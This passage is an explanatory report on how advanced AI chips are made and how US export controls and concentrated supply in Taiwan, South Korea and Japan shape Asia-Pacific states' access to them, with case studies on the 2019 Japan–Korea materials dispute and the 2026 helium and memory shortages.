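# AI chip export controls and concentrated chip supply in the Asia-Pacific: what states can do

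## How AI chips are made and who controls their sale

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200. A few firms, most of them in the Asia-Pacific, make the main parts of the most advanced accelerators. The United States government decides through licences who may buy or use most of the finished chips. It claims that authority even over a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a customer in Malaysia, on the grounds that American technology went into making it.

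A state that makes few or no AI chips depends on factories and export permissions that others control. It can join the American system of controls, try to stay on workable terms with both the United States and China, or pay in advance for some protection against losing supply. The value of each option depends on the country's place in the production chain and on whose consent it needs to buy chips.

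### From a design in California to a data centre in Johor

The four leading US designers of AI accelerators are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. Engineers at these companies lay out the circuits with specialised software, much of it from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys. They then send the design files to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others).

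The foundry needs machines that it cannot build itself. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that commercially sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the other equipment, which deposits thin films of material, etches them away and inspects the result.

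TSMC uses these machines to build circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The logic die does the chip's arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, though in a second estimate it assumes 12 weeks.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the logic die with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Manufacturers stack memory dies on top of one another and mount the stack right beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes of it, and the later B300 carries 288. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 HBM had grown to about two-thirds of the four designers' spending on components.

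During packaging, TSMC places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon full of very short wires, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This step happens about eight weeks before shipment and cannot start without the memory, so a late delivery from South Korea can hold up logic dies already finished in Taiwan.

Other companies specialise in simpler packaging and in testing. MacroPolo, a research outlet on China's economy, names ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China as the main ones. Malaysia has a long-established packaging and testing industry centred on Penang, where ASE also has a plant. The industry handles many kinds of chips, including ordinary ones used in the same servers as AI accelerators. The advanced packaging of the accelerators is still done mostly in Taiwan.

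Contract manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese, mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers. Foxconn and Quanta are two of the largest. A common type of server holds eight accelerators, while newer designs connect several dozen in a single rack so that they work as one machine. The racks then go to data centres in places such as Tokyo or Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. They need electricity, cooling and a fast network before anyone can use them.

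### What the chips are for

Compute is the processing capacity available for AI work, counted in chips or in operations per second. Developers need so much of it because they train AI models on data. NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) contrasts this with older software, where a person wrote out the steps and a computer carried them out.

An AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. During training, chips run a batch of text or images through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with further batches for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, involves no adjustment, but the chips must still run data through the model to produce each piece of every answer.

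One chip cannot run or train a large model, most obviously because it has too little memory. A model of one trillion numbers, at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so fifteen are needed just to hold the model. Training takes several times more memory, since the chips must also store the adjustments they are calculating.

Time is the harder limit. A training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take one H200 5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 16,000 years, if the chip managed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, somewhat under half its rated speed. Fifty thousand chips sharing the work perfectly would finish in about four months.

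Chips never share the work of a training run perfectly. They have to exchange results repeatedly during the run, and a slow connection leaves expensive processors idle. Fifty thousand accelerators scattered across a country's offices and universities therefore can't replace fifty thousand in linked data halls. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in its summary of a January 2025 US rule, describes large clusters of chips as necessary for training the most advanced models.

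Inference is easier to spread over several sites than training, because a small group of chips can serve one user's request without waiting for the others. But a popular service has millions of users at once, so it too needs many thousands of chips. Even a government that only wants its hospitals and ministries to use a leading model, rather than to train one, needs compute somewhere. That compute may be in another country, because users can reach an accelerator over a network without possessing it.

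### Export licences and goods with two uses

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, usually for a stated use. Most goods do not need one, but it is illegal to ship an item on a control list to a restricted destination or buyer without a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for such goods and decides on licence applications with other agencies.

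The US Bureau of Industry and Security gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act covers exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. An owner in Singapore who sells a controlled chip to another buyer in Singapore may therefore need permission from the US government.

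The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses its foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or tools. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the rule is applied to AI chips because manufacturers outside the United States produce many of them and rely on American technology to do so.

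A chip sale that needs a licence may still be approved. Officials start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or neither, in which case they weigh each application on its merits. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended its chip controls to further countries, it set a presumption of approval for most of the newly covered buyers and a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Buyers who expect approval still face delay, paperwork and the possibility that the policy might change.

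The case for restricting civilian goods is that some also have military uses. US policy under the 2018 act is to restrict such "dual-use" goods when they would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of American security. Accelerators are hard to control on this basis because the same H200 can rank videos for a shopping site or run weapons simulations with no change to the hardware. Regulators therefore rely on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, and who owns the company that will use it, though they may not always be able to check these.

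The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added to its reasons for export controls over time. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it cited China's development of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, its faster military planning and logistics, and its surveillance of its own citizens. A year later, BIS put more weight on AI models themselves, which could help design and operate such weapons. By 2024, it had added the concern that AI might help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction.

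Controls based on what a buyer could do with the chips will also block harmless uses, as companies said from the start. In comments on the 2022 rule, one respondent warned that firms unable to understand such a complex rule would refuse lawful sales out of caution. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's fear that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, though it simplified parts of the text, and it acknowledged a general concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. Suppliers' caution would affect small buyers most, since a supplier may well decide that a small order does not justify the cost of legal advice.

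Whether an advanced AI chip needs a US export licence depends partly on where it is delivered. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a chip bound for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, needs a licence unless the company receiving it, or that company's ultimate parent, has its head office in the United States and the required reports go to the Bureau (BIS). Malaysia is one of five countries where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, the unlicensed transfer of a controlled chip to a buyer or place that needed a licence. Japan is not one of the five, so the same chip can go to a data centre in Tokyo without that licence, though it may need a different one if the data centre will do large amounts of work for Chinese companies.

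### US policy since October 2022

The controls have grown "in fits and starts", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The main steps are these:

- October 2022: BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips and to the machines for making them.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits on chips and extends licensing to more countries.
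- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for the whole world.
- May 2025: BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule two days before most companies have to comply.
- January 2026: BIS agrees to consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case.
- November 2026: BIS extends licensing to large-scale remote access by Chinese companies and to five more countries.

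The AI Diffusion Rule was an explicit American ranking of the region's states. It exempted 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, capped exports to about 120 other countries, and shut out China, North Korea, Russia and Iran, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The caps were national allocations of computing power. Approved data-centre companies could receive separate allocations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule also covered the unpublished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models.

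Industry and America's partners protested, and the Trump administration echoed their complaint when it abandoned the scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Eighteen months later the same administration introduced new licence requirements specifically for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A Malaysian company that began planning a data centre in January 2025 faced a national cap, then no cap, then a licence requirement within 22 months, about as long as a large data centre can take to build.

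Policy towards China also tightened at some points and eased at others. The January 2026 change put into effect President Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Some of its conditions concern supply more than security. Exporters must certify that the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them. These conditions apply only to sales to China and Macau, but they set a precedent that other buyers have reason to notice, because a government that licenses a scarce product can also use the licence to decide which buyers are supplied first.

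### Four groups of states

The region's states have very different things to offer in this system. China falls outside the grouping below because it is the main target of the controls and also makes chips, buys them and supplies minerals.

| Group | States | What they bring | What they need from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Chip fabrication and packaging; memory; equipment and materials | American designs and software, Dutch machines |
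| Data-centre hosts | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia | Sites, power and network connections | Accelerators, and US licences for many of the buyers |
| Buyers with large home markets or minerals | India, Australia | Customers in India's case, raw materials in Australia's | Accelerators |
| Small buyers | New Zealand, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and the Pacific island states, among others | Little that a chipmaker could not find elsewhere | Accelerators, or compute that they rent from another country |

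Some states belong in two rows. Malaysia hosts data centres and packages and tests chips, so foreign chip companies depend on it for more than land and electricity. Japan makes equipment and materials but imports most of the accelerators in its own data centres. Singapore has chip factories, though none that makes leading accelerators, and Indonesia mines nickel on a large scale. Australia and New Zealand are close American allies or partners and were both on the exempt list of January 2025, but only Australia has minerals to bargain with.

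## Chokepoints: when concentrated supply gives power

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one state or firm can close to others. It has few suppliers, its product has no workable substitute, and new capacity takes longer to build than buyers can wait. A large market share is evidence of only the first of these three conditions.

Medical masks turned out not to be a chokepoint because they are simple and cheap to make. In early 2020, the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and American factories met less than a tenth of demand. When China kept its masks for its own people, American shops ran out. Within a year, US factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, according to *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), an essay on sanctions and export controls.

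The essay also sets a high threshold for market share, close to 90%. Nvidia sells more than 85% of AI chips, and traders use the dollar in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions. The United States takes only about 13% of the world's imports, so an exporter that loses the American market can still sell to most of the world.

How long a buyer can manage without new supplies depends on what it buys. A chip factory uses gases and chemicals every day and stops when they run out. An accelerator keeps working for years after deliveries stop, as long as its owner can get spare parts. A country that loses access to new accelerators therefore keeps the data centres it already has and falls behind gradually.

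A supplier must also be able to bear its own losses from cutting off supply. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect them, but one economist cited in the essay estimates that a 25% US tariff on Canadian goods would cost American households about $700 each. Washington exempted most of the trade, and by December 2025 its effective tariff on Canada was 3.1%.

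### How states turn networks into weapons

*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the best-known account of how governments use such positions. Farrell and Newman argue that a newcomer to an economic network gains most by connecting to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs to save money, and governments later discover that they can use them against other states.

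Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It began as a private project to replace slow and insecure telegrams. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its usual way of sending payment instructions to nearly all other banks.

A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The United States and its European allies could do both with SWIFT as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States collected enormous amounts of information through American companies and cables, but no domestic law allowed it to order other countries off the network.

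To control a hub, a state therefore needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that can give it orders. Farrell and Newman distinguish this kind of control from two older sources of economic power: a large home market that foreigners want to enter, and one country's reliance on another for a particular good.

The United States has both the jurisdiction and the institutions to control the supply of AI chips. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to what they make, and BIS has the staff and legal powers to license it. Licensing also gives Washington a form of surveillance, because applicants must state who will receive the chips and for what use. Few smaller states control anything comparable. Farrell and Newman think that only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China benefit much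 from this kind of power, though others may be able to disrupt a network.

The theory fits financial messaging systems better than chipmaking equipment. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains* (2022), a conference paper on US controls against the Chinese company Huawei, criticises the theory for treating supply chains as maps of connections. Looking at chip-design software and chipmaking equipment, it finds that how long a chokepoint lasts depends on how firms in the chain work together, which of them dominate it, and where their commercial interests lie. The criticism is fair, because a chipmaker cut off from a machine has to find another that does the same job, whereas a bank can switch to another messaging system if enough other banks join.

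Farrell and Newman themselves raise the more serious objection, that using a chokepoint gives others a reason to build around it. They report that Washington's move to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from its supply chains led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Countries not yet targeted also take precautions. China saw US sanctions block Russian firms from parts of the American financial system in 2014, and launched its own cross-border payment system a year later. That system now has about 1,700 participating institutions.

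It is still much smaller than SWIFT, and *How to Fight an Economic War* describes it more as insurance against a crisis than as a replacement. The dollar's share of international payments even rose in the three years after the G7 countries froze Russia's reserves in 2022. The essay attributes this to the euro, the pound and the yen looking just as risky, because their governments had joined the freeze. Using a chokepoint therefore weakens it slowly, and even more slowly when the main alternatives belong to states that act together.

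### Factories, packaging and printing machines

TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, Newtalk, 2026). These shares cover chips of every generation, including old designs for cars and household appliances, so they understate TSMC's lead in the processes that accelerators need. TSMC's production lines for those processes were full.

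Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but a designer that switches from TSMC must adapt its circuits to the new manufacturer's process, which can take a year or more. Adding capacity takes longer. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to remarks published by the industry website SemiWiki. If a buyer with six months of chips in stock had to wait for a new factory, it would go at least a year and a half without supply, then have limited supply until the factory reached full output. Leading-edge fabrication meets all three conditions, which is why governments worry so much about losing Taiwan's output.

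Advanced packaging is scarce too, but companies can expand it faster. In July 2026, Wei described capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining logic and memory, as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*; OSAT partners are outside packaging and testing companies). According to industry rumours, packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and TSMC's CoWoS output may reach 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*).

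A partial substitute for CoWoS is also emerging. TSMC used to mount accelerators on a single slice of silicon, but they have outgrown it, so TSMC is moving to a version that embeds small silicon bridges only where dies need to connect. Intel sells a competing bridge method. TrendForce expects TSMC's version to remain the main one until 2028 because it is more mature and wastes fewer chips, but thinks Intel may pick up orders that TSMC cannot fill (蘇, 2026, *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*). Packaging is a chokepoint today, but competitors will probably loosen it before the others.

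ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet machines is the clearest example of a chokepoint. The most advanced foundries cannot operate without these machines, as War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy, points out. ASML began developing the technology in the late 1990s, and chipmakers first used it for mass production around 2019. A newcomer could learn from ASML and might need less time, but no foundry could wait even ten years for new machines.

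A ban on sales of new ASML machines would work slowly, because a foundry would keep the ones it has. The Dutch government could put pressure on a foundry faster by restricting ASML's maintenance and spare parts. The United States has this leverage too, because the machines contain American components.

### Measuring concentration in memory

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results. The sum, known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many small firms. A market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines.

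In the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. The calculation is:

50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913

A quarter earlier the shares were 58%, 21% and 21%, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,246. The market looks less concentrated on this measure, though no new supplier had entered and all kinds of memory were in short supply.

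The index also treats the two Korean firms as independent, which is right for a buyer worried about price, but they count as one supplier for a buyer worried about an export ban because the same government can stop both. Counting by the country of the head office gives 83² + 18², or 7,213, close to twice the original figure. This figure is still approximate, since Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

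The index also doesn't measure how long a new supplier would need to enter the market. Three face-mask makers with the same shares would also score 3,913, but a rival could open a mask factory within months. In HBM, customers can shift orders between existing suppliers fairly quickly. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM sales against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). But a supplier can sell a new generation of memory only after its customers have tested and approved it. TrendForce found that even SK Hynix, the long-standing leader, lost months on its latest generation because of a signalling problem. A company that had never made HBM would need years to start supplying it.

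A failure at one Korean company would hurt HBM buyers, but they could get through it. If the South Korean government stopped exports, however, Micron could not make up the shortfall.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea, 2019

Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints circuit patterns. Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu make about 90% of the world's supply, by common industry estimates, and nearly all the resist for extreme-ultraviolet machines. Factories tune their processes to a particular resist, so switching suppliers takes months of trial production. Stockpiles don't help for long, because resist deteriorates within months. In theory, photoresist therefore meets all three conditions.

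Japan tested its power as a concentrated supplier on 4 July 2019, when it ended bulk export licences to South Korea for photoresist and two other materials. Exporters then needed individual licences, which could take about 90 days. Japan blamed weak South Korean controls on sensitive goods, but South Korea saw the move as retaliation for a 2018 ruling by its Supreme Court that ordered a Japanese company to compensate Koreans for forced labour during colonial rule. In August, Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations.

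The Korea International Trade Association's figures for the first five months of 2019 show how much South Korea relied on Japan for each material:

| Material | Use | Japan's share of Korean imports | How Korean buyers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning wafers | 44% | Local firms learned to make it at high purity |
| Photoresist | Printing circuit patterns | 92% | Samsung turned to a plant in Belgium, and the government courted foreign makers |
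| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible displays | 94% | Local firms expanded their own production |

No major Korean chip factory is known to have stopped. Samsung and SK Hynix drew on their stocks and searched for other suppliers, and Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist in August. South Korea's chip export earnings fell by about a quarter in 2019, but the decline had begun in late 2018, when memory prices dropped.

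South Korea replaced Japanese supplies of some materials much more than others. By 2022 Japan supplied less than a tenth of South Korea's imported hydrogen fluoride but still about three-quarters of its imported photoresist. The Belgian plant was a joint venture of JSR, so Samsung still depended on a Japanese company even though it had avoided Japan's export licensing. It avoided the licensing because Japan's controls applied to goods leaving Japan. A rule like the American one, which can cover goods made in foreign factories with American technology, might have closed the Belgian route as well.

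The restrictions also hurt Japanese suppliers. Stella Chemifa and Morita Chemical, which make hydrogen fluoride, lost Korean business, some of it permanently. Japan lifted the restrictions on the three materials in March 2023, as relations improved and South Korea dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization.

The dispute is good evidence that using a chokepoint speeds up substitution, at least where local firms already have most of the skills. Japan never imposed a full embargo, so the dispute is weak evidence that South Korea could have survived one. South Korea was also in an unusually strong position. It had two of the world's largest chipmakers as customers and a chemical industry able to take over some of the work, whereas a country that imports finished accelerators has neither.

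### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The word "chokepoint" originally meant a narrow passage, such as a strait or canal. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, argues that these passages remain vital but that the modern problem extends well beyond them. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 showed that a passage for gas tankers can also be a chokepoint for chip factories.

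About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran hit a few ships there with cheap drones and missiles, and other tankers stayed away while those carrying Iranian oil sailed on. Analysts had assumed that Iran would need many mines to close the strait, and would not do so because it exports its own oil that way. Iran did not own a hub of the kind that Farrell and Newman describe, and it did not need a licensing agency. Farrell and Newman had also used oil as an example of a market too diversified to have a single point of control, which now looks overconfident.

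The closure affected chipmakers through their supply of helium, which Qatar extracts from its natural gas. Factories use helium to cool wafers, among other things, and it has no substitute in chipmaking, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East supply squeeze* (Hsiao, 2026). It is also hard to stockpile, since a shipping container keeps it liquid for only about six weeks.

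Taiwan made itself far more dependent on Qatar for helium than the world market required. Qatar produces roughly a third of the world's helium, far below the share that would normally suggest a chokepoint. But Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the customs category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

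Iranian missiles also struck a Qatari gas facility in March, so reopening the strait would not have restored supply at once. On 10 July China, worried about its own needs, temporarily banned helium exports. By mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). CBS News reported in *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) that the world was still short of helium in October.

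TSMC appears to have kept producing throughout. In April its managers told investors that events in the Middle East might raise the prices of some chemicals and gases, but that it was too early to say by how much, according to VectorShift's (2026) summary of the call. The company shipped more wafers in the second quarter than in the first. Taiwan's power supply was also exposed, because around half the island's electricity comes from imported gas and Qatar had been one of the main suppliers. TSMC's full production lines suggest that enough fuel arrived from elsewhere, no doubt at a higher price.

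Helium was therefore a chokepoint for a small number of buyers for a few months, and the largest of them had the money and the alternative suppliers to get through it. A smaller chipmaker without TSMC's purchasing power may have had a harder time. The new arrangement also creates a concentration risk, as Wang (2026) notes in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. East Asia's chipmakers now rely for their helium on the United States, which already licenses their most valuable products.

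### The memory shortage of 2026

Buyers can also run short when nobody is deliberately withholding supply. DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers, became scarce in 2026 because AI companies wanted so much of it. Global DRAM revenue rose 24.5% from the previous quarter to more than $192 billion in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 80%.

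Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together took 87% of that revenue, and all three had moved production towards their most advanced products. This caused a shortage of older types of DRAM without any government action. Smaller Taiwanese firms partly filled the gap, and sales at one of them, Nanya, rose by 60% in a quarter. DRAM has few suppliers, no good substitute and factories that take years to build, so it would make an effective chokepoint if Seoul chose to use it.

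Long-term contracts strongly influenced who got memory first. SK Hynix has such agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). The large American cloud companies negotiated multi-year contracts and then ordered still more server memory (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, based on TrendForce's figures). Such contracts now cap the price of about half of all purchases.

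Buyers without contracts pay most of the increase that the ceilings spare contract buyers. TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter. If the ceilings limited the increase to 5% for half the market, the other half would have to pay about 20% more for the average increase to reach 12.5%, the midpoint of that forecast. Makers of phones and personal computers were already struggling to afford further increases.

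TrendForce tracks prices and revenue, not the order of deliveries, so its figures do not prove who was served last. It was most likely small customers who had no long-term contract and could not afford to outbid a cloud company. These would include most governments and universities in smaller Asia-Pacific economies, which buy servers a few at a time through distributors. Good relations with Washington or Beijing would have done little to get them served sooner, but a contract signed a year earlier might have helped.

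## Which chips and buyers need a US licence

A customer with a signed supply contract may still have to wait for a US licence. The exporter must check both the chip and the buyer to find out whether it needs one. If it does, its chances of approval depend heavily on the review policy BIS applies.

### Measuring a chip's power

BIS rates chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

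The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so without this adjustment the score would depend on which format the manufacturer chose to quote. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, BIS uses the highest figure. BIS ignores the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for data in which half the numbers are zeros, because the chip reaches those speeds by skipping operations on the zeros.

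Category 3A090.a of the US control list covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The category also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced dies in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

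The density threshold stops designers from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under 4,800. A die the size of the H100's would have a TPP of about 4,800 at a density of 5.92, so BIS in effect holds small chips to the same standard as large ones.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limits. The 2022 rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia sold China a version of its A100 with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection speed from the definition in 2023. Nvidia then built the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lower category, 3A090.b, begins for chips of its density. But the US government can immediately require a licence for a chip below the published thresholds by sending the company a letter, as it did in April 2025 for Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China.

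### American law in a Taiwanese factory

Suppose TSMC makes an accelerator in Taiwan and the designer ships it straight to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The chip never enters the United States and may contain no American parts, but US export law still covers it if it meets two conditions. It must belong to a controlled category such as 3A090, and it must be the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or of a factory whose main equipment is itself such a product. TSMC's factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so accelerators made there meet the second condition.

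The foreign direct product rule is harder to avoid than an older American rule on foreign goods with US components. The older rule generally applies only when controlled American content makes up more than a quarter of the product's value, so a manufacturer could avoid it by buying parts elsewhere. The foreign direct product rule can apply to chips made with American machines, and no advanced foundry can operate without those machines.

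A sale can fall under US jurisdiction without needing a licence. Before November 2026, most Malaysian companies could buy the accelerator without a licence, but the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed one. BIS at first applied the foreign direct product rule to accelerators only for certain destinations and Chinese-owned buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it worldwide, and Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept that extension when it formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. BIS can therefore add a country to the licence list, as it did with Malaysia, without first extending its authority over chips made in Taiwan.

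American officials cannot simply search a factory in Taiwan, but TSMC has strong reasons to comply with US export controls because it needs American machines, spare parts and customers. After BIS extended its jurisdiction to foreign-made chips for Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying the company, then its second-largest customer, within months.

### Obligations on Asian manufacturers

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced new requirements for foundries and packaging companies to check their customers. These companies must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in category 3A090.a unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list, or they have other evidence that the chip falls outside it. Under the original rule, a trustworthy packaging company's confirmation that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors was enough. An H100 has 80 billion, and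 a leading phone processor has about 20 billion. The November 2026 rule narrowed these exceptions, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. TSMC has a large legal department to handle these checks, but a packaging firm in Penang may find it simpler to refuse an unfamiliar designer's order.

South Korean memory makers have needed licences to sell HBM to China since December 2024. BIS put HBM into its own category, 3A090.c, with a threshold low enough to cover every type then in production. The rule applies to memory stacks exported on their own. Once TSMC has mounted a stack beside a logic die, the exporter classifies the finished accelerator instead. Samsung probably lost more Chinese business than SK Hynix, which was already selling most of its HBM to Nvidia and other customers outside China.

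BIS also extended its jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment built abroad, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. Japan and the Netherlands had already introduced their own equipment controls. BIS did not exempt exports from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia.

Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory factories in China, and for years they had open-ended US permission to bring in equipment. BIS ended that permission on 31 December 2025 and instead approved shipments for 2026. TSMC received a similar annual licence for its factory in Nanjing. The United States can now withhold permission each year, though these factories take years to pay for themselves.

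### Named buyers and Chinese head offices

The Entity List names organisations that American officials consider a threat to US security or foreign policy. A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. Suppliers usually need a licence to send a listed organisation anything under US jurisdiction, even goods that other buyers can get without one, and BIS reviews most applications with a presumption of denial.

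Companies can easily get around a list of names by using subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023, and two years later had to add six of its subsidiaries by name, including one in Taiwan. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that would automatically extend a listing to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule that November during a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

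For advanced chips, the headquarters test already covers such subsidiaries. An exporter needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its head office in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. This applies even if the buyer is not on any list or under any suspicion. If Tencent opens a subsidiary in Malaysia, suppliers need a licence to send it an H100 because Tencent's head office is in Shenzhen, but they don't need one to send it ordinary office computers.

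Exporters may struggle to apply the test, even though its wording is clear. In May 2025 BIS advised companies to watch for hidden Chinese ownership and to verify buyers' statements about how the chips would be used, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks. A distributor in Singapore may know its customer's registered owner but not who controls that owner.

### The dispute over foreign subsidiaries

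On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips without restriction, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, BIS announced that the headquarters test still applied.

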